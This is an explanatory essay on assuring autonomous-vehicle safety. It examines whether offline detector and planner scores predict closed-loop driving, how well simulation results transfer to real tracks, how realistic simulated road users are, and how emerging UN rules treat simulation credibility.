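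Defenders also point out that companies can game fixed tests. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust fully only while the test was running. The cars passed even though the test had numerical limits and objective procedures. A safety case that included measurements from ordinary driving would have been more likely to expose the difference.

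The most convincing reply is to make the developer commit to predictions. If a company states before release that hard stops for pedestrians will average no more than ten a week, a count of 25 contradicts that prediction, however persuasive the rest of the argument is. The company can raise the threshold afterwards, but a reviewer with both versions can ask why. The UN rules give authorities access to the safety case and regular reports from the road, so authorities could make this comparison. Because the rules do not set thresholds, authorities would still have to insist on ones strict enough that a dangerous car would exceed them.

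## Do component scores predict how the vehicle behaves?

Refining a safety goal into component requirements is useful only if a vehicle drives safely once its components meet them. For a learned function, the requirement is usually a score on recorded data, so the vehicle needs to drive more safely when the function scores better. An invented example shows how a score can improve without making driving safer.

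Two detectors look for pedestrians in a test set. Half of the pedestrians are near (closer than 26 metres) and half are far. Detector A finds all of the near pedestrians and 70% of the far ones, for an average of 85%. Detector B finds 60% of the near ones and 95% of the far ones, for an average of 77.5%. A developer who requires an average of at least 80% would accept A and reject B.

A car using either detector might travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), take 0.5 seconds to react and brake at 6 m/s². It would cover 7.5 metres before the brakes act and almost 19 while braking, about 26 in all, so only detection at long range could prevent a collision. If a person missed at long range stays missed until it is too late to stop, and the car keeps braking once it starts, a car with detector A would hit 30% of the people in its path and a car with B would hit 5%.

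At 10 m/s the same car stops in about 13 metres, so it can still stop if the detector finds a person soon after they come within 26 metres. With detector A, the car now hits nobody. Detector B misses 5% of people at long range and misses 40% of those people again at short range, so with B the car hits 2% of people.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 77.5% |
| People hit at 15 m/s | 30% | 5% |
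| People hit at 10 m/s | 0% | 2% |

An engineer who knows the stopping distance can write a better requirement for each speed, so the example does not refute refinement. It does mean that someone has to check whether developers' scores predict what the car does. Researchers check this by calculating open-loop scores for many systems, running the same systems in closed loop, and measuring the correlation between the two sets of results. A correlation of 1 or −1 means one result follows exactly from the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

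### Detection scores and collisions

The most direct test of detectors is *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained eight designs of lidar detector and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors. They tested each one in a driving system in the CARLA simulator, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense city traffic, and changed only the detector between runs.

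They compared several offline scores with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which is the share of the route completed, reduced for collisions and traffic violations. One was average precision, the standard detection score used in the stop-sign example. Another, the nuScenes Detection Score, also includes errors in position, size, heading and speed. Two others measure how far the planned path moves when the planner gets the detector's output instead of perfect information.

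| Offline score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average shift of the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Shift of the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The correlations are given as absolute values. These results support the case for refinement. The offline scores separated better detectors from worse ones fairly well, and they took about four minutes to calculate, compared with three days of simulated driving per detector.

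Several features of the experiment favour a high correlation, however. Including half-trained detectors widened the range of quality, and telling a poor detector from a good one is easier than choosing between two good ones. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the offline scores from data logged during the same simulated drives. A developer normally scores a detector on a fixed data set before it has driven anywhere, and that score may predict the driving less well. The driving system took its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator, so errors in those could not affect the driving. With only 16 detectors, the true correlation behind the 0.81 could be from about 0.5 to 0.93, so the order of the scores is much less certain than the overall finding. Schreier and colleagues warn that they used a single planner and that another might depend on different cues.

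### Why a good score on a recording can mislead

Component scores are a much less reliable guide to the vehicle's behavior for the parts of the system that predict and plan. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) trained a varied set of networks for simulated city driving and found that their prediction errors on recorded data correlated poorly with how well they drove. The correlation was especially low for recordings of expert driving from a single forward-facing camera, the set-up most researchers used.

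Planners had the same problem five years later. The usual open-loop score was displacement error, the average distance between the path a planner proposes and the path the human driver took. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) compared planners on nuPlan, a large benchmark built from recorded traffic, and found that open-loop and closed-loop results were misaligned. In closed loop, a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned ones. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, notes that the rule-based planner may have had an unfair advantage because the surrounding cars follow a similar formula, the intelligent driver model.

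A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), gives four reasons for the disagreement:

- **The planner creates its own situations.** Suppose a planner drifts 5 centimetres to the left every second. On a recording, each four-second test starts from the human driver's position, so the error never exceeds 20 centimetres. If the planner drives the car and does not correct the drift, it is a metre off after 20 seconds.
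- **Several paths can be right.** A planner that passes a parked van on a wider line than the human did loses points for a safe choice.
- **Nobody reacts.** A recorded driver does not brake or swerve when the planner cuts in.
- **The rest of the system matters.** The planned path still has to pass through steering and brakes, which follow it imperfectly.

A planner can also score well without any information about the road. Wang and colleagues, in the 2026 study described below, recount an experiment by Li and others in which a simple network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results on a widely used data set. Most recorded driving continues much as it began, so a network can score well by extending the current motion, even though it would hit a pedestrian in its path.

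Predicting other people's movements adds another complication because they respond to the car. A prediction changes what the car does, which changes what nearby drivers do and therefore whether the prediction comes true. In a recording, their responses are already fixed. *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) calls this difference between recordings and real driving the dynamics gap. Computing time also affects driving, so a slower predictor may be more accurate on recordings and still lead to worse driving.

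Some prediction scores also don't penalize guesses that would be harmful in traffic. A predictor may propose several paths for each pedestrian and be scored only on the one closest to the path the pedestrian actually took. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) points out that a car has to deal with the other proposals too. If one of them wrongly predicts that a person on the pavement will step into the road, the car may brake unnecessarily.

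### Scoring the consequences of a plan

Researchers have since replaced displacement error with scores that estimate a plan's consequences. The best known come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that moves a simulated car along a planner's four-second plan and scores the result on collisions, departures from the road, near misses, progress and comfort. In its first version, the other road users follow their recorded movements.

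*NAVSIM* (2024) reports that this score followed closed-loop results better than nuPlan's own open-loop score did. The agreement improved when the closed-loop drives lasted 4 seconds instead of 15, as one would expect if errors build up over time. It changed very little when the surrounding vehicles could react. Their reactions were simple ones generated by the intelligent driver model, so reactions may still matter a great deal on a real street.

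Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, extended the method to test whether a planner can recover from its own errors. The planner first plans four seconds of driving from a real recorded scene and receives a score s₁. It then plans again from several nearby positions, for which the researchers generated camera images in advance. These positions lie up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, and at intervals of 5 metres along the road. Each new plan gets a score, and the final result is

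s₁ × (w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + … + wₙqₙ)/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where q is the score from one position and w is a weight that falls steeply with that position's distance from the end of the planner's first plan. A planner that tends to drift left therefore has to show that it can drive on from too far left.

Cao and colleagues compared scores for 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, with their results in eight-second closed-loop drives in nuPlan. The new score had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for scoring a single plan and almost none for displacement error. So most of the improvement over displacement error came from checking for collisions and progress, and the new score's second stage added a smaller amount.

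A correlation of 0.89 leaves about a fifth of the variation between planners unexplained. The 83 results are not fully independent, because the planners belonged to only five families. One family simply continues the car's current motion, and including very bad planners makes a high correlation easier to reach. The planners in this comparison knew the true position of everything around them, so it provides no evidence about perception errors. It also does not test how pedestrians react to the car, because pedestrians in the pseudo-simulation follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

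Wang, Jiang and colleagues at Bosch asked in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) whether NAVSIM scores predict results in a different simulator. They collected published results for systems that plan directly from sensor data. Eight systems had complete results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts. They compared only how the systems ranked on each benchmark.

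| Open-loop score | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| Full NAVSIM score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions for which the car is at fault | 0.45 |

Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 for displacement error across seven systems, which is not statistically significant. The correlation calculated from the seven pairs of scores they print is even weaker, at −0.14.

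The low correlation for collisions may not be a concern for writing safety requirements for a planner, because it has other possible explanations. All eight systems scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on avoiding collisions, so there is little variation to correlate with anything. With only eight systems, the true correlation could also be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The closed-loop driving score also measures much more than safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. One of the benchmark's two scoring protocols also multiplies by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. Under that protocol, a car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, one point more than a car that completes it with no penalties except two for driving too slowly.

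SafeDrive had the best open-loop results for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but ranked fifth of eight systems in closed-loop tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which they say led to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. But they took the eight driving scores from the other protocol, which records slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. Slow-driving penalties therefore cannot explain its lower closed-loop ranking, and the cause is still unknown.

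The eight systems also differ in sensors, network design and training data. Wang and colleagues cite Waymo research which found that closed-loop failures fall predictably with open-loop error within a single family of networks, but not across families. If so, a developer can use an open-loop score to compare successive versions of a planner, but a regulator cannot use it to compare planners from different companies. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* treats scores like NAVSIM's as "proxy evidence" and recommends adding at least one reactive closed-loop test.

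### Weighting errors by their effect on driving

The obvious fix for detector scores is to count an error more heavily when it matters more to the car, but the right weights depend on the car's speed. In the opening example, if far pedestrians have a weight of 1 and near ones a weight of 0, A scores 70% and B scores 95%. This is the right order at 15 m/s but the wrong order at 10 m/s.

Schreier and colleagues tried the opposite weighting, in which nearby objects count more. It raised the correlation between average precision and collisions from 0.90 to 0.955, the highest in their study, probably because in many collisions the detector had missed a road user directly in front of the car. The correlation with the driving score fell, because this weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. The right weights depend on speed, traffic and what the developer wants to predict.

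Other weighted scores include more of the physics of a crash. *EPSM* (2025) combines errors in detecting objects and lanes and uses a model of collision severity. The paper states that the score cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) defines simple geometric conditions on the box that a detector draws around each object, and checks the resulting score against collision rates in closed-loop simulation. Researchers need to do that check for every such score, because a sensible-looking weighting can predict driving no better than plain average precision.

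The scores based on the planned path predicted collisions worst, even though they directly measure how a detection error changes the plan. One likely reason is that the distance between two paths does not show the direction of the change. The distance is 2 metres whether the error makes the car stop 2 metres too early or 2 metres too late, on top of the person. A planner-aware score therefore has to compare what happens on the two paths.

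False alarms also need to be weighted. Singh and colleagues, whose method derives perception requirements from simulated driving, suggest that a detector needs both few misses and few false alarms on a highway, but that few misses may be enough in a pedestrian zone, where needless braking at walking pace does little harm.

### From a table of errors to a probability

A more ambitious fix is to calculate the probability that the vehicle meets its goal. In *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021), Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a detector gives each answer for each kind of object. They write the goal in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen, such as "the car always stops before a person on the crossing". They then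 combine the detector and the car's controller into a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

Let C(z | y) be the probability that the detector reports z when the truth is y. The chance that the car moves from state s to state s′ is the sum of C(z | y) over every report z that makes the controller choose that move:

P(s → s′) = Σ C(z | y).

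The probability V(s) of meeting the goal from state s then follows from the states after it:

V(s) = Σ P(s → s′) V(s′),

with V = 1 once the car has stopped safely and V = 0 once it has hit someone.

Suppose a detector finds a person in 95% of looks and reports one on an empty road in 1%. The car gets three looks before it is too late to stop. If it brakes after a single detection, its chance of stopping with n looks left is

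Vₙ = 0.95 + 0.05 Vₙ₋₁, with V₀ = 0,

so V₃ = 1 − 0.05³. The car fails to stop once in 8,000 encounters. But on an empty road it brakes needlessly in 3% of cases. An engineer might therefore let it brake only after two detections in a row.

| Braking rule | Fails to stop for a person | Brakes on an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| One detection | 0.0125% (1 in 8,000) | 3% |
| Two detections in a row | 5.2% (1 in 19) | 0.02% |

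The detector and its score are the same in both rows, but the failure rate changes by a factor of more than 400, so a requirement on the detector alone cannot guarantee either result. With this method, an engineer can start from the permitted rate of collisions and work back to the entries in the table of errors, a link that refinement usually lacks. Badithela and colleagues demonstrate the method on a simple case with a car and a pedestrian on the pavement, and show how the probability changes with the vehicle's parameters and the detector's precision and recall.

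The weak point is the assumption that a miss in one look doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. The lane-centring thresholds depended on the same assumption. If a detector that has missed a person has a 90% chance of missing them again, the car with the one-detection rule fails in 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 4%, of encounters instead of 0.0125%. Engineers can add a state for "missed last time" to the chain, but they have to measure the chance of a repeat miss on sequences of images, because an ordinary confusion matrix doesn't contain it. They also need separate tables for different distances, since an average over near and far people would bring back the problem of detectors A and B.

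### Networks without an inside to specify

All these methods need a point inside the system where engineers can compare a detector's output with the truth. An end-to-end network may not have such a point. Engineers can still score the path, as the comparison of NAVSIM and Bench2Drive did, but without a detector they have nothing to apply the 95% to.

One answer is to restore interfaces between modules. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a design that is trained as a whole but keeps separate modules, with readable outputs between them or on side branches. Engineers could then write requirements for those outputs. The paper still predicts that today's module-by-module assurance will reach its limits in fully autonomous driving, because such assurance cannot handle circular reasoning.

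A side branch may draw a correct box around a pedestrian on the display while the network plans a path without using that box. The network would then meet the requirement on the box, but the requirement would be irrelevant to the driving. Engineers can test for this fault by removing the pedestrian from the internal representation and checking whether the path changes. If it doesn't, a good detection score is no evidence of how the vehicle will drive.

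Another answer leaves the network unchanged and adds a separate safety filter that overrides dangerous commands, like the monitors that enforce formal driving rules. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) lists several kinds, including filters that predict where a command would lead and filters that calculate which dangerous states the car could reach. It also identifies three common failures of learned planners in closed loop: they stall, move towards a predicted conflict, or brake and accelerate abruptly. A filter directly addresses movement towards a conflict, but it cannot make a stalled car drive on, and its overrides may add to the abrupt braking. Like the monitors, a filter also depends on perception, so it still needs a component requirement for detection, to which engineers could apply the method of Badithela and colleagues.

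Developers can also drop internal requirements and specify only the behaviour of the whole vehicle. The safety-case approach of the new UN rules allows this in principle. But this makes the cause of a failure hard to find, a concern Japan has raised at the UN.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the UN working group first identify the issues that end-to-end systems raise, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. A later Japanese status update, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, reports that governments and industry both consider Regulation 185 generally applicable to end-to-end systems and do not want to treat them as a special case. Both also recognise that explaining decisions and finding root causes are important. Japan now proposes to begin discussing whether separate requirements are needed, which could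 lead to changes in the regulation or only in its guidance.

GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems on the agenda of the working group's session in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026. A separate UN group on AI in vehicles has not finished its reference document and has asked for an extension until June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29*. Treating end-to-end systems like any others is fair to developers, but it does not settle what they should submit in place of component evidence.

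### What would settle the question

Refinement depends on the claim that any component that meets its requirement will produce a safe vehicle, and none of the experiments so far tests this. A correlation measures whether better scores tend to go with better driving, and it can be 0.9 even if one detector passes its requirement and the car then runs people over. The systems in these experiments also fail far too often to resemble a product. The best of the eight that Wang and colleagues compared completed only 70% of its short routes without an infraction. A score that separates bad systems from mediocre ones may be useless for separating good ones from excellent ones.

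A decisive experiment would fix the planner, the operating conditions, the detector requirement and the permitted collision rate in advance. Researchers would then score many detectors of different designs on recorded data and test every one that passed in closed loop. If 60 passed and none led to more collisions than permitted, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of similar detectors that pass would exceed the permitted rate. They should also test the rejected detectors in closed loop to see whether the requirement excludes safe ones, as the average score did with B at 15 m/s. Repeating the experiment with a different planner would show whether the requirement depends on the planner.

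The computing would be feasible. To show that a car hits fewer than one person in a million encounters, testers need about three million simulated encounters without a hit. For 60 detectors, that is 180 million runs. At one second per run, 1,000 simulators could finish in about 50 hours if they didn't generate realistic sensor data, which is slow. But detectors need that data, so the tests would take more computing. The result would apply to real streets only as far as the simulator is realistic.

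A single detector that met its requirement and still made the car dangerous would refute only that requirement. Supporters of refinement could then write a better one, which is how they expect the method to work. But if they had to correct the requirement after every change of planner, the evidence of safety would come from the closed-loop tests, and the requirement would only record their results.

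## Do results from simulation hold on the road?

Closed-loop tests can replace road miles only if a car that passes in the simulator would also pass on the road. The difference between a simulated test and the corresponding real one, called the reality gap, can cause two kinds of wrong verdict. False confidence means the car passes in simulation but would fail on the road, so a dangerous fault stays hidden. A false alarm is the reverse. It hurts nobody directly, but engineers may spend weeks on a fault the car doesn't have, or make it brake more often than necessary.

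*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* divides a test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. The examples here are illustrative:

| Part | Possible difference from reality | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The simulated road is level, but the real one slopes down, which lengthens braking. | False confidence |
| Actors | Simulated drivers never make room for a merging car. | False alarm |
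| Perception | The simulated lidar returns too few points from a person. | False alarm |
| Localisation | The simulator gives the car its exact position, but satellite positioning is a metre out. | False confidence |
| Actuation | The simulated brakes act instantly. | False confidence |
| Control | The software runs on a faster computer than the car's own. | False confidence |

Most of these parts can also err in the other direction.

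### What researchers have measured

The same survey started from 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. Of these, 179 (76%) try to reduce it, and 222 (94%) report a procedure for measuring the gap or validating an improvement.

The 94% covers different kinds of evidence. A study counts if it compares simulated camera images with real ones, even if no car drives. The survey sorts the most relevant measures into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies use measures from more than one family, nine from at least three, and three from all four. Only eight report how often the system passed or failed, or how often it disengaged.

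Even if a simulator's sensor data match those from the road, the two tests may not give the same verdict. More lifelike images may leave the car's driving unchanged, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure if the car stops close to the limit. Researchers would have to show that a difference in the images changes how the car drives, and that this changes the verdict. Even the 61 studies may not do this, since a study can report both image quality and crash rates without testing whether one affects the other. The survey may also underrepresent methods that failed, because it counts publications and researchers may be less likely to publish failures.

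### The same tests in simulation and on a track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compared safety verdicts from simulated and real runs. They built a digital twin of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and ran Baidu's Apollo software both in the simulator and in a real Lincoln sedan. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and walked on. They counted a run as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

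Fremont and colleagues ran 1,294 tests in simulation, and about 2% were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat on a track: two that had been unsafe, three that had passed but were close to unsafe ones, and two that had clearly passed. They ran these 23 times with a pedestrian dummy on a moving platform.

| | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in simulation | 5 runs | 3 runs |
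| Safe in simulation | 1 run | 14 runs |

The simulation correctly predicted whether a run would be safe in 19 of 23 runs. Its predictions were correct for 62.5% of the runs it predicted to be unsafe and 93.3% of those it predicted to be safe. This is good evidence that simulation can identify tests worth running on a track, one of the questions Fremont and colleagues set out to answer. It is much weaker evidence that a simulated pass can be trusted. With one wrong pass in 15, the true rate of wrong passes could be from 0.2% to 32%, and repeated runs of the same test are not fully independent.

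Even a low rate of wrong passes matters, because passes are far more common than failures. If the rates from the track applied to all 1,294 tests, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures and 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes would be unsafe on the track, so the simulator would have missed more than four-fifths of the unsafe cases. The real share missed is probably lower, because three of the five passing tests were close to the unsafe region. None of the five runs of the clear passes was unsafe, although one came within 29 centimetres of the limit.

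The result also depends on the pass criterion. One of the five confirmed failures broke the limit by only 6 centimetres. With a limit of 2.4 metres instead of 2.5, only half of the predicted failures would have occurred on the track. With a limit of 3 metres, two of the 15 predicted passes would have been wrong.

A low average error is not enough, because individual runs can be far more dangerous than the simulation predicts. On the track, the car stayed an average of 1.5 metres farther from the pedestrian than in simulation, so the simulated distances were conservative on average. But in one test that passed in simulation with a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, the real car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, a near miss. Two more track runs of the same test gave minimum distances of 5.73 and 6.36 metres, close to the prediction, so a tester who ran it only once could have reached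 either verdict.

Fremont and colleagues list several possible reasons for the differences. The real car could start from a slightly different place because of positioning errors, someone had to start the dummy by hand, the simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers. When they reproduced recorded track runs in the simulator, the simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope properly. Repeated simulations of one test also differed. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not yet accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car.

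The software dates from January 2019, and both driving systems and simulators have improved since. The dummy also followed its programmed movement whatever the car did, so the experiment left out the difficulty of simulating how pedestrians react to a car, which better graphics cannot remove.

### Finding which part causes the difference

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made the test real one part at a time. They used a small car with a camera and lidar, indoor tracks with obstacles, and both modular and end-to-end driving software. They ran hundreds of tests in four forms:

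| Form of test | Car's movement | Sensor data |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Real | Real, with virtual objects added |
| Real world | Real | Real |

Comparing the first two forms isolates the effect of the car's movement, and comparing the second with the third isolates most of the effect of perception. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that pure simulation understated how much real runs vary. Using the real car made the movement realistic but did not remove the perception errors, which affected the driving more than differences in movement. Mixed reality came closest to real behaviour and was the only form that reproduced the real system's failures.

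This gives developers a reason to spend on real sensor data before spending on a better model of the brakes. The priority could be different for a full-size car, because small errors in grip or braking matter much more at 100 km/h than at the speed of a model car in a 6-metre room. The obstacles also stood still, so the experiment does not cover the part of the gap that comes from actors.

Running a scenario in two simulators is much cheaper than repeating it on the road. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired detailed simulators with simpler ones that give the driving software perfect information about its surroundings or use simplified physics. They ran a sample of scenarios in both and trained a classifier to predict when the two verdicts would agree. They then used the simple simulator only for scenarios where the classifier predicted agreement with high confidence.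 All others went to the detailed one, because missing a failure is worse than reporting a false one.

In more than 27,000 runs with two driving systems, this method used 31% fewer runs in the detailed simulator than testing there alone, yet found on average 2.1 times as many failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Choosing between the simulators at random did not produce the same gains. The simulators' disagreements must therefore follow patterns that a classifier can learn, at least in these three scenarios.

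Developers could try the same method with the detailed simulator as the quick test and a track as the slow one. The classifier would predict which simulated verdicts need checking with a real car. Collecting enough training data would be the main obstacle. Fremont's team needed about eight people and half a day to set up one scenario, and another half day for about 25 runs. At 25 runs a day, 1,000 paired results would take 40 days. Without such data, agreement between simulators is weak evidence of how the car will behave on the road, because both simulators may leave out the same thing.

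### Other drivers respond to the car

A simulator that is accurate for one driving policy may be inaccurate for another, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue in their paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Better simulation of sensors and physics would not solve this problem. Suppose a simulator predicts one policy's crash probability to within one in a billion, and the developer then replaces that policy. With a probability of one in 100 million, the new policy does what they call a "weird action", which confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may not model how people react to this action, because the old policy never did it. Its error for the new policy would then be about ten times the error the developer had accepted.

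A more ordinary example is pulling out at a junction. The old software pulls out only if the next car is at least 8 seconds away, and the vehicle needs 5 seconds to clear the junction, so nobody has to slow down. Simulated and real results agree, whatever the simulator assumes about how drivers brake. New software pulls out when the next car is 4 seconds away, so the approaching driver has to slow down. If every simulated driver does so but one real driver in 500 is looking at a phone, the simulator predicts no crashes, while there could be two per 1,000 such manoeuvres on the road. Validating the simulator with the old software could not have revealed this error, because the old software never depended on the other driver's reaction.

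Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that validating a simulator for one driving policy does not guarantee its accuracy for another, but they leave open how often a simulator would fail in this way. Road miles driven with the old software have the same weakness, but it matters more for simulation because developers want to use simulation to avoid collecting new miles after each update.

A simulator trained on ordinary traffic learns from thousands of people who merge early, late, politely or aggressively, which gives it far more examples than the reactions to one automated car would. If the new software pulls out as some human drivers do, the simulator may predict the response well. But the recordings contain no examples of responses to actions that no human driver would take, and people may also treat a car differently once they notice that nobody is driving it.

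### How realistic simulated road users are

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a benchmark for simulated road users. A model receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and generates possible versions of the next 8 seconds, with up to 128 road users. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that the score combines measures of how road users move, how they interact (including collisions and time to collision) and how they keep to the road. For each measure, the evaluator uses the generated versions to estimate how likely the recorded behaviour was, so a model scores well if that behaviour is common among its versions.

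*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists results from the 2025 test. *AutoWorld* (2026) introduces a later model that scored slightly higher under the same evaluation protocol.

| Simulated road users | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Keep a constant speed and direction | 0.3985 |
| Controllable model of Lu and colleagues | 0.7145 |
| SMART-R1, the best model that Lu and colleagues list | 0.7855 |
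| AutoWorld | 0.7865 |
| The recorded traffic itself | 0.8330 |

The best models have closed about 89% of the gap between constant motion and recorded traffic. By this measure, simulated road users have become much more like real ones, so developers have little reason to test with simulated drivers that ignore everything around them.

The realism score is less informative about safety. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the model with the highest realism score, 0.755, collided more often and completed its driving tasks less often than models trained mainly by driving against copies of themselves. AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.14% in nuPlan traffic, compared with 23.91% for the next-best method, but real traffic has far fewer collisions. A tester who counts crashes in such a simulation has to work out how many happened because a simulated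 driver made a mistake that a real person would not have made.

The benchmark also evaluates only some road users, favouring those with a long enough record after the starting point, according to *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026). Someone who soon disappears behind a van may therefore be left out. The paper adds rates of collisions, road departures and traffic violations for whole scenes, which makes such gaps easier to notice.

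A high score does not answer the objection of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, because the evaluator compares the simulated traffic with what people did in the recording. The recording does not show how a driver would have responded if the automated car had pulled out 4 seconds earlier. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* makes the same point about learned simulators in general. A simulator that matches recordings may not match real traffic once the car leaves the recorded path.

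Nobody knows exactly how other road users would react, so testers can try a range of reactions. Lu and colleagues let testers adjust how strongly each simulated road user favours safety, keeping to the road, low speed or gentle acceleration. A developer could then check whether a merge remains safe as the surrounding drivers' behaviour changes. The main results cover road users adjusted to drive more carefully or gently, so the developer would still need convincing models of careless ones.

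Such controls need checks of their own. An early version of the model satisfied the preference for low speed by bringing 76% of the affected road users almost to a standstill. Without the check on speed, a tester might have mistaken this for cautious driving. In the final version, the affected road users kept about 95% of their recorded speed.

### Assessing a simulator's credibility

No simulator is accurate for everything, so a credibility assessment has to establish what a particular simulator can be trusted for. It could proceed in four steps, shown here for the GoMentum tests:

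1. The developer states the scope. The simulator is to predict whether one version of Apollo keeps 2.5 metres from a single pedestrian who hesitates at one junction. The scope excludes other traffic and people who react to the car.
2. The developer collects validation data from matched physical tests. These must be separate from the data used to build or tune the simulator, or the comparison will look better than it should. Here they are the 23 track runs.
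3. The developer calculates an error bound for the quantity that decides the verdict, which is the minimum distance to the pedestrian.
4. The developer lists the known limits, such as the sparse lidar points and the unmodelled slope, and explains how each could change a verdict.

In the third step, the largest error in the dangerous direction was 3.9 metres. If the next run is comparable to the previous 23, the chance that its error exceeds the largest so far is one in 24, or about 4%. An assessor who accepts that risk could trust a simulated pass only if the car stayed at least 2.5 + 3.9 = 6.4 metres away. None of the five passing tests met this threshold, since the largest simulated distance was 5.95 metres. The rule would have caught the near miss, but only by requiring a track test for every simulated pass. To reduce the chance to one in 1,000, the developer would need 999 comparable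 runs.

This makes the trade-off between the two errors explicit, because a wider margin reduces false confidence but means more safe results need checking. A more accurate simulator would allow a smaller margin, so an assessor can measure an improvement in the simulator by how many passes no longer need a track test.

The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to show that their simulations are credible. A June 10 proposal listed on GlobalAutoRegs, dated two weeks before the vote, would add a paragraph requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs used to run a simulated test) and identify its limitations. These duties match the first and last of the four steps. Draft guidance from UNECE also covers frameworks for simulation credibility. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, earlier UNECE guidelines recommend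 comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about situations the comparison did not cover.

Manufacturers will probably have to argue in the safety case how large an error is acceptable, and authorities will have to judge that argument. Authorities should look closely at what a validation leaves out. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, combines virtual tests with physical checks but allows manufacturers to assume ideal perception in the virtual tests. A good virtual result can therefore be sound evidence about braking and steering, but it does not show that the car would have detected a pedestrian.

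An assessment can also go out of date. A new camera, a retrained network or a change to the simulator may affect only some of its claims. Repeating every physical test after each update would remove much of the benefit of simulation, but repeating none would ignore the objection about new driving policies. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* proposes making controlled changes, then comparing full revalidation with a targeted version to measure how many physical tests the targeted version saves and how many wrong verdicts it misses.

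### Experiments that would settle when to trust a pass

The first experiment needed is a larger version of the GoMentum study. Researchers would fix the software, the scenario type and the pass criterion in advance, then repeat a random sample of simulated passes with a real car. They would also repeat a second sample, drawn from passes close to the limit, where wrong verdicts are most likely, and report the two groups separately. Finally, they would repeat some simulated failures to measure false alarms.

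The researchers should report how many scenarios passed in simulation but failed on the track, and how many did the reverse. A single agreement rate would not be enough, because if 1% of scenarios are dangerous, a simulator that passes every scenario is right 99% of the time but misses all the dangerous ones.

If 300 randomly chosen passes all held on the track, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of passes in that type of scenario are wrong. At 25 runs a day, this would take 12 days. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 are wrong, they would need about 30,000 runs, or 1,200 days. Track tests can therefore establish that a simulator is good enough to find faults or compare software versions, but they cannot confirm its predictions about very rare crashes.

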